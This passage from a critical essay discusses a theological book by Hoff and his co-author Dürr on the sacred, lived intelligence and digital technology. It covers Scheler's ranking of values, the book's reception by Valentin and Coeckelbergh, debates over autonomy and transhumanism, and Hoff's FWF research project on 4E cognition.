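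He takes the ranking of values from Scheler, who held that we perceive values by feeling, much as we perceive colours by sight. Sensory values such as pleasantness rank lowest, followed by vital values such as health, mental values such as beauty and justice, and finally holiness. Scheler thought that higher values last longer and that people can share them without dividing them. Two people who share a loaf get half each, but both can hear the whole of a sonata. Hoff and Dürr see this ranking as a return of Augustine's *ordo amoris*, the right order of love, which people upset when they love a created thing as if it were God.

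Critics object that Scheler's ethics cannot explain why people in different periods and cultures value different things. Hoff responds on page 432 by distinguishing the objective ranking of values from the rules of preference by which a culture decides what to put first in practice. Modern societies, he argues, give priority to what is feasible. Applied to his hospital, this would mean that the managers who count tasks and not conversations have adopted a rule that favours what they can measure, rather than discovered that conversation is worthless. On page 476 Hoff adds that people can recognise a good in anything. We might therefore expect different cultures to notice different goods.

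He also uses Scheler's theory of *ressentiment*, a lasting grudge that distorts judgement, to explain why people sometimes deny a value altogether. Scheler pointed out that the fox in the fable only calls the grapes sour and doesn't claim that sweetness is bad. People consumed by ressentiment go further and disparage the value they have failed to attain.

Hoff's reply shows that cultural variety is compatible with an objective ranking of values, but not that such a ranking exists. If every culture that ranks values differently must be following a distorted rule or acting out of resentment, no observation could count against Scheler's ranking. The ranking is also dangerous because it places holiness above life. A martyr can appeal to it when she gives up her own life, but so can a fanatic when he takes someone else's. Hoff therefore has to explain how to distinguish the sacred from its counterfeits.

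### Argued for or presupposed?

Hoff begins his answer with idolatry, arguing in the essay on scientific agnosticism that the biblical tradition started from the rejection of self-made gods, before anyone had a theory of monotheism. He thinks everyone is tempted to make such gods, because nobody can organise a life or a body of knowledge without treating something as ultimate. He includes scientists who believe in unchanging laws of nature, and writes, "We have never been secular". His argument is a good reason to examine one's own ultimate commitments, but even if everybody treats something as ultimate, it doesn't follow that anything is ultimate.

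Hoff relies more on experience. He describes a wooden statue of the Virgin Mary that moves a Tyrolean farmer to pious action every morning. The farmer doesn't choose this effect, and Hoff refuses to divide it into a neutral piece of wood and a feeling that the farmer projects onto it. Elsewhere in the essay, he argues that the strangeness of quantum physics has a counterpart in everyday perception, and he illustrates this by asking the reader to hold up a finger. If you look at the finger, the background blurs, and if you look at the background, the finger blurs. Hoff calls the blur an objective property of the physical field, not a subjective illusion. Even if he is right about the blur, the statue is a harder case, because anyone who holds up a finger will see the blur, but the statue doesn't move everyone who sees it. He could answer that the people it doesn't move lack practice, like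 listeners who can't follow a fugue. But practice might also produce the experience it is supposed to reveal.

The farmer appears in a passage about persuasive technologies such as ChatGPT, which, according to Hoff, also move people to do things they had not foreseen. So something can move us from outside without being sacred. As a further test, Hoff and Dürr call artefacts sacramental if they lead people's desire towards its fulfilment in God, and idolatrous if they encourage rivalry and self-worship. Anyone can use the criterion for idolatry, but the criterion for the sacramental assumes that there is a God in whom desire finds fulfilment.

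Hoff presupposes that the sacred is objectively present. His descriptions make it intelligible to people who have had such experiences, but they don't rule out other explanations of those experiences. Hoff and Dürr argue that nobody can think about technology from a value-neutral position. They declare their own position to be Christian and allow that other religious and even secular approaches are possible.

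### Minimal religion and its ABC

The second part of Hoff's book describes how people might become receptive to the sacred again. "Minimal religion" is his name for religion in a world that the Christian confessions no longer organise. He starts from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's remark that religion seems to lack a medium of its own, as money is the medium of the economy, and proposes spirituality as that medium (p. 321). Following Foucault, he defines spirituality as a movement that gives a person access to truth and changes that person's being. A student can learn the periodic table without changing as a person, but she can hardly learn to forgive that way. Because people seldom manage such changes alone, Hoff wants guides to lead them through. He also distances himself here from Radical Orthodoxy, whose proponents, in his view, hope to get rid of modern nihilism by telling a better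 story.

The "ABC of Christian spirituality" sets out what such guides would teach. The first letter stands for what Meister Eckhart, the Dominican mystic who died around 1328, called indistinction. Two cups are distinct because each is one thing and not the other. God is not a thing beside other things, so God is not distinct from creatures in this way. In *Die kosmische Seinsfülle des „großen Gegenüber“*, Hoff attributes the same view to the Christian Platonists in general and adds that pantheism goes too far. The practical lesson, which he had already drawn in the 2020 essay, is that people have to let go of every fixed image of God and of themselves. He thinks this is good advice for a world obsessed with selfies.

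The second letter is Augustine's responsiveness. When Augustine listens to what is innermost in him, he finds a voice that points beyond him. Hoff and Dürr conclude that God's grace comes first and makes people free, so people do not already possess a freedom they can use to accept or refuse it.

For the third letter of his ABC, Hoff turns to Nicholas of Cusa, who treated spirituality as a medium of knowledge. Cusa's model of a thinker was a layman who carves spoons, and he regarded science as an art of conjecture that requires skill and an awareness of its limits. This part of the ABC is the easiest for secular readers to accept. A biologist who uses AlphaFold cannot check how the network reached its answer, so much depends on her attentiveness and her judgement of where it is likely to fail. Hoff argued in 2024 that such research has to rely on the researchers' virtues as well as on tested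 procedures.

### The Trinity and the first millennium

On page 381 Hoff gives the triangle of nature, technology and culture a theological meaning. Following Cusa, he associates nature with God the Father and technology with the Son, the divine Word, whom the Father begets as his "art". Culture corresponds to the Holy Spirit, who proceeds from both as will and affect. Hoff and Dürr trace the idea to the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who replaced understanding with art in Augustine's triad of memory, understanding and will.

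The main consequence is that technology need not be a misfortune. Stiegler explained technology through the Greek myth in which Prometheus steals fire for human beings and the gods punish them with Pandora's box, so that every technology is both a remedy and a poison. Hoff and Dürr reply with Genesis, where Adam and Eve cultivate the garden before the Fall. This gives a Christian reason to hope that technology can serve a good purpose. The parallel with the Trinity adds no evidence for the triangle itself, which rests on Leroi-Gourhan's work. It is also in tension with Hoff and Dürr's warning in the 2025 article against assigning memory to the Father, understanding to the Son and will to the Spirit, as if each lacked what the others have. Hoff would presumably answer that he means the three corners of the triangle to be just as inseparable.

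The last chapter returns to the Christianity of the first millennium. Hoff wants to recover its teaching from its prayers and rituals, and he rejects the idea that Jesus was an autonomous person in Kant's sense. He discusses, among other councils, the second Council of Nicaea (787), which defended the veneration of icons. This fits his theory that artefacts awaken the sense of the sacred, and the book's cover, a digital composition, includes a sixth-century icon of Christ from Mount Sinai. On page 543 he concludes that the digital transformation has destroyed people's receptivity to the sacred. The early Christians had placed holiness rather than the human being at the centre, and he considers this the only way to preserve what is human.

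One advantage of the paradox is that machines cannot threaten human worth if it comes from outside, from the sacred that addresses people. Those who instead base human dignity on an ability, such as reasoning or proving theorems, have to worry each time a machine acquires it.

### An infant and an unbeliever

But responding to the sacred is also an ability, and people have it in different degrees. Hoff emphasises that a newborn baby responds to a smile, but nothing suggests that she transforms herself in response to the sacred. If only those who actually do so are human, she is not human. It is more charitable to read "gift" as a potential, especially since the preface describes people as maturing into full persons. This reading includes most infants, but not one with a brain injury so severe that she will never be able to respond in this way. Hoff, who opposed brain death as a criterion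 of a person's death, would certainly not want to exclude her.

Hoff's theology allows him to include the child, because on his account grace precedes anything a person can do, and the sacred addresses her whether or not she can answer. This protects her completely, but it changes the argument. She now differs from a computer because God calls her and does not call the computer, rather than because of a capacity that an observer could look for in both. Philosophy of mind will not help a reader who doubts that God calls her.

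Another difficulty is that a person without religion could accept most of Hoff's account of lived intelligence without accepting the Trinity or the councils. Suppose a woman who believes in no god loses a friend, realises that her own time is limited and gives up a career she never wanted. In the 2020 essay, Hoff says that Christians called such insights "supernatural", meaning that they matter to everyone but that no argument can compel anyone to have them. In this broad sense she has responded to the sacred, and she might accept that description.

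Hoff and Dürr also hold a narrower view. They follow Augustine, who argued that whoever loves the apostle Paul for his righteousness really loves God, because God is perfect righteousness. They also say that people can find unity only in their creator and remain torn without him. On this view, an unbeliever either loves God without knowing it or lives a life that lacks its centre. She would probably reject both descriptions. Hoff can include her in his definition of the human only by claiming to know her motives better than she does.

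## How theologians and philosophers received the book

The book's first reviewers focused on what people should do if the sacred is objectively present and did not ask whether it is. Coeckelbergh reviewed the book in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, in December 2021, and Valentin reviewed it in the theology journal *Theologische Revue* in September 2022. A library catalogue lists a third review, by Günter Bader, from 2022.

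Coeckelbergh and Valentin both had ties to Hoff. Coeckelbergh had signed the 2017 manifesto with him. In the preface, Hoff thanks Valentin among the friends and colleagues who discussed the book with him and criticised drafts. Valentin does not mention this in his review. Their praise is therefore weak evidence that the book persuades people outside Hoff's circle, but their criticism counts for more because they share much of his outlook.

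### Valentin misses the spiritual guides

Valentin thinks Hoff shows convincingly how mindless and inhuman it is to treat everything as feasible and to divide mind sharply from matter. He likes the breadth of Part 1, which ranges from physics and perception to constitutional law and the new tribalism. But he notices that Hoff wavers over Kant. In the preface, Hoff counts Kant among the "late medieval Scotists", together with Habermas and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, a group too varied for the label to be very informative. On page 90, however, Hoff wants to keep Kant's motto *sapere aude*, usually translated "dare to know". He connects it with the older meaning of *sapere*, to taste, and says people should acquire a taste for wisdom on their own initiative. Hoff needs this more favorable reading of Kant because he can hardly ask people to resist automated decisions without asking them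 to judge for themselves.

Hoff prefers the first millennium to the Enlightenment, which invites the suspicion that he is a reactionary. Valentin rejects this charge, which he attributes to unnamed interested parties. He points out that Hoff approvingly quotes Nietzsche on rulers who soothe their conscience by posing as the servants of older and higher commands. Hoff also appeals to the ethics of Emmanuel Levinas and Jacques Derrida, who put the claims of the other person first, and he reminds Radical Orthodoxy that this ethics arose in the modernity that movement condemns. This is good evidence of Hoff's intentions, but less scrupulous readers could still use his ranking of values to justify higher commands of their own.

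Valentin's main complaint concerns Part 2. He finds the long debates about the origin and defence of Scheler's ethics tiring, and he sees no real theme beyond specialist disputes in the pages on Friedrich Schleiermacher and Rudolf Otto, two classic Protestant theorists of religion. In his view, Hoff keeps abandoning illuminating lines of thought for excursions into the history of ideas. Valentin suggests that Hoff could have moved this material into four to six journal articles and cut about 150 pages, more than a quarter of the main text, without loss. He also thinks the last chapter feels tacked on, and he had to wait until page 536 for a conclusion.

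The detours try the reader's patience and also take the place of an explanation Valentin had hoped for, of how Hoff's spiritual guides, whom Hoff calls "manuductors", would work. The gap is serious because Hoff's whole remedy depends on them. If people can't change themselves alone, they need to know who is fit to lead them and how to recognise a guide who is exploiting them, but those just beginning to acquire a taste for wisdom are the least able to tell.

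Valentin nonetheless expects the last chapter to cause trouble among German-speaking theologians. Karl Rahner (1904–1984), probably the most influential of them in the twentieth-century Catholic Church, had started theology from the question of what a human being is. Hoff reverses the order and starts from the sacred. Valentin thinks Hoff is only restoring the limits that Rahner himself had set, rather than rejecting him. Hoff regards Rahner as an ally against a purely technical civilisation. In their 2025 article, Hoff and Dürr quote Rahner's warning that humanity could survive biologically and technically and still die collectively, by turning back into a termite state of exceptionally resourceful animals.

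### Coeckelbergh asks about artificial intelligence

Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology in Vienna, praises Hoff's attention to power and agrees with him that talk of superintelligence distracts from more urgent ethical and political problems. He expects philosophers to be most interested in Hoff's attack on dualism. Many of them blame Plato for the division between mind and body, but Hoff uses Plato and Augustine, along with Merleau-Ponty and Fuchs, to overcome it.

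Coeckelbergh wonders whether Hoff is too pessimistic about new technologies of the self. He asks whether artificial intelligence, once freed from transhumanist ideology, could help people towards healing or salvation, and whether digital devices could find a place in everyday spiritual life. He suspects that Hoff, who opposes dualism, may himself be too dualistic when he sets human beings against technology. Coeckelbergh takes Hoff's own observation that transhumanism has an apocalyptic side as a sign that religion and technological culture are already entangled, though he admits that he doesn't know all the answers.

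The objection exposes a tension in the book. If solutionism rather than digital technology is to blame, as Hoff writes in the preface, people with a different attitude should be able to use the technology well, and the answer to Coeckelbergh's question is yes. But on page 543 Hoff concludes that the digital transformation has destroyed people's receptivity to the sacred. If that were literally true, neither a device nor a guide could help them.

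### Media that enliven or exhaust

Hoff and Dürr offered a more hopeful view in 2025, without mentioning Coeckelbergh or his review. They argue that media can inspire people or drain their energy, depending on the cultural and spiritual practices in which people use them.

They explain how one medium can do both with Husserl's example of a melody. A listener hears each note while still holding on to the earlier ones and anticipating the next. Husserl called this holding on "primary retention". Recalling the tune a day later is "secondary retention", or memory in the ordinary sense. Stiegler added "tertiary retention", the score or recording that preserves the tune outside anyone's mind. The recording affects both hearing and memory. It can help a woman rediscover a song from her youth and hear something she had missed. But an archive can also crowd out her own memories, like the algorithm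 that takes over the photo album.

Hoff and Dürr are more hopeful than Stiegler because of how they read Genesis. They hold that technology has been ambiguous only since the Fall, so its harmful effects are not part of its nature. They expect people and technology to produce things together that nobody could have thought of before, provided people receive this cooperation as a gift.

This answers the charge of pessimism, at least for readers who share the belief in creation. It helps less with Coeckelbergh's question about artificial intelligence. Scores, diaries and recordings do nothing until someone uses them, but a chatbot replies, and could take over part of a spiritual guide's work. Suppose a man talks to one every evening about how he has treated his family. He answers its questions about what he regrets, and after a week he apologises to his daughter. Hoff and Dürr would have little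 reason to object. But he might instead find the conversations so soothing that they replace the change they were supposed to help him make, and he never apologises.

The user's habits are only part of the explanation. Hoff and Dürr deny that either technology or society alone determines technology's effects, and they ask how engineers would have to design technology for a good life. They cite Spiekermann, who has developed a method for building values into technical systems from the start. A company that earns more when conversations last longer has a motive to build the soothing chatbot, however devout its users are. The article would be more useful if Hoff and Dürr had applied their view to such a case. They write that they want to help Christians discern the spirits in matters of technology, and they make so much depend on spiritual practices, but they do not say how a parish should assess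 a particular app. Valentin wanted Hoff to answer the same practical questions.

### Does autonomy mean needing nobody?

Their article appeared in a special issue of the *Zeitschrift für Theologie und Philosophie* on a trinitarian anthropology of technology, for which Dürr and Hoff (2025) wrote the *Editorial*. Most of the other contributions whose arguments are known extend the project. *The Origins of Trinitarian Anthropology* (Grube, 2025) sets out its basis in Augustine, and *The Trinity Reflected in Art* (Fröhling, 2025) sets out its basis in Meister Eckhart. Hoff had thanked Grube, Fröhling and Dürr in the preface to his book. *Existential Absolutism* (Steinmann, 2025) proposes five additions, including a culture of revelation that extends into poetry and a different concept of technology that develops a dynamic of its own.

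Caroline Helmus, a theologian at Tübingen, disagrees with Hoff on a central point, the meaning of autonomy. In *Autonomy Does not Mean Autarchy* (2025), she observes that people often justify the technological transformation of human beings by appealing to autonomy, and that Hoff and Dürr attack this idea of freedom because it leaves out relationships. She replies that they have misunderstood autonomy, which means deciding for oneself rather than autarchy, or self-sufficiency. People can decide for themselves while depending on others for their language, upbringing and health.

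The distinction weakens one of Hoff and Dürr's arguments. They point out that marketing psychologists make a living by steering customers who feel they have chosen freely, which shows that the feeling of autonomy is unreliable. But a customer who discovers the trick resents it because she wanted to decide for herself, so the example depends on autonomy being worth having. Hoff could accept this, since he regards autonomy as something people have to cultivate. He and Dürr deny only that anyone is radically autonomous, and Helmus doesn't need to claim that anyone is.

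A theological disagreement remains. Helmus draws on the Catholic theologian Thomas Pröpper (1941–2015), who made freedom the basis of his system. Pröpper argued that God's love can reach people as love only if they are free to accept or refuse it, because nobody can be forced to love. Hoff and Dürr think theologians in this Kantian tradition get the order wrong by putting freedom before grace. Pröpper could agree that God gives people their freedom and still insist that they can then refuse God. Hoff and Dürr also hold that the first human beings could refuse God, and that they lost their freedom by doing so. The dispute is therefore about whether people today still have enough freedom to answer God before grace restores it.

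This also matters for technology. If Hoff and Dürr are right, a society that only protects free choice will not produce free people, because people also need practices that make them receptive. If Pröpper is right, the first duty is to protect people's power to refuse, and this duty applies to spiritual guides as much as to technology companies. Rainer Gottschalg (2024) also starts from freedom. In *Freiheit als Leitkategorie der „Digital Theologies“*, he uses it to connect the logic of theology with that of technology, and asks whether the digital transformation is changing the conditions under which people can speak meaningfully of God.

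### Can a Christian be a moderate transhumanist?

Other German-speaking theologians have been friendlier to transhumanism. Benedikt Göcke, a philosopher and theologian at Bochum, argued in "Christian Cyborgs" (2017) that nothing in the Christian faith contradicts the aim of changing human nature through technology, and that Christians should support moderate enhancement. Hoff rejects this "moderate transhumanism" in a footnote on page 24, along with a similar attempt by Johannes Grössl. He thinks Christians can learn from transhumanism only by looking back at the theological errors that produced it. By contrast, he thinks theologians of the last century were right to find something that pointed to the future in the critics of religion from Feuerbach to Freud. He suggests that transhumanism is to these critics as farce is to tragedy in Marx's remark about history repeating itself.

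The footnote explains why Hoff doesn't want to negotiate with transhumanists, but it doesn't show that Göcke is wrong. Hoff can't object that enhancement violates an untouched human nature, since he believes there has never been one. His account of tools gives him a better argument. Göcke's proposal requires a standard for recognising improvements, and Hoff thinks new tools change what people want. A man who gets an implant to concentrate better may come to value only the work it helps him do, and then he will naturally call the implant a success. But learning to read also changes what people want, and few regret it. Hoff's argument supports caution about enhancement, and Göcke could take it as advice on how to be moderate.

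Göcke and Grössl (2021), in *Anthropologie der Digitalisierung*, differ from Hoff on which questions are worth asking. They consider a superintelligence possible in principle, and they want philosophers to investigate whether machines could be conscious and whether they could have rights. Hoff puts superintelligence and robot rights aside. Göcke and Grössl also list benefits alongside dangers throughout, such as new knowledge alongside manipulation, and believe that societies can still steer digitalisation politically. But Hoff would welcome their point that digitalisation can only produce a model of reality, and that every model leaves something out.

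Dürr is closer to Hoff, whom he names among the thinkers who have influenced him most. In *Transhumanismus*, a popular account of his doctoral research, Dürr (2023) welcomes progress but rejects transhumanism. He argues that transhumanism is only one interpretation of scientific and medical progress, so people can reject it and still want to relieve suffering. Unlike Hoff, he tries to preserve what is legitimate in its aims. As an example of good technology, he gives phone settings that let users decide when the device may disturb them.

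Dürr also places transhumanism in the long history of attempts to breed better human beings, including those of the Nazis, and claims that its supporters have failed to separate themselves from this past. Most of them would reply that they leave the decision to individuals, whereas the Nazis sterilised people by force. This is an important moral difference, but it is less clear how free the decision would be once employers or insurers expected people to improve themselves. Dürr can use Hoff's criticism of *homo economicus* to argue this point.

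### From the book to a research project

Austria's science fund, the FWF, is supporting Hoff's project "4E Cognition in Theological Anthropology" with €302,526 from September 2023 to February 2028, which allows him to test some of his ideas against current science. The four Es describe the mind as embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted in practice and extended by tools. Hoff's team wants to combine theories of this kind with Augustine, Aquinas and the Christian hope for the resurrection of the body. Its international partner is Catherine Pickstock of Cambridge, a founder of Radical Orthodoxy, so Hoff has kept in contact with that movement despite his reservations about it. The 2025 article with Dürr came out of this funding. Academics were still discussing the book that year. A research centre at the Catholic University of Eichstätt announced a symposium on it for 17 January 2025.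 The announcement appeared in *Trinitarische Technikanthropologie*, the poster for a lecture Hoff was to give the evening before.

The project could also raise a problem for Hoff. According to the FWF's summary, supporters of these theories hold that parts of a person's technological environment help to constitute her thoughts, not just cause them. This fits Hoff's view that people have always thought with the help of prostheses. But if a notebook can be part of someone's thinking, it is hard to see why a language model could not be. A mathematician who works out a proof with a language model would then be combining lived intelligence and machine calculation in a single train of thought, and Hoff would have to explain where one ends and the other begins.
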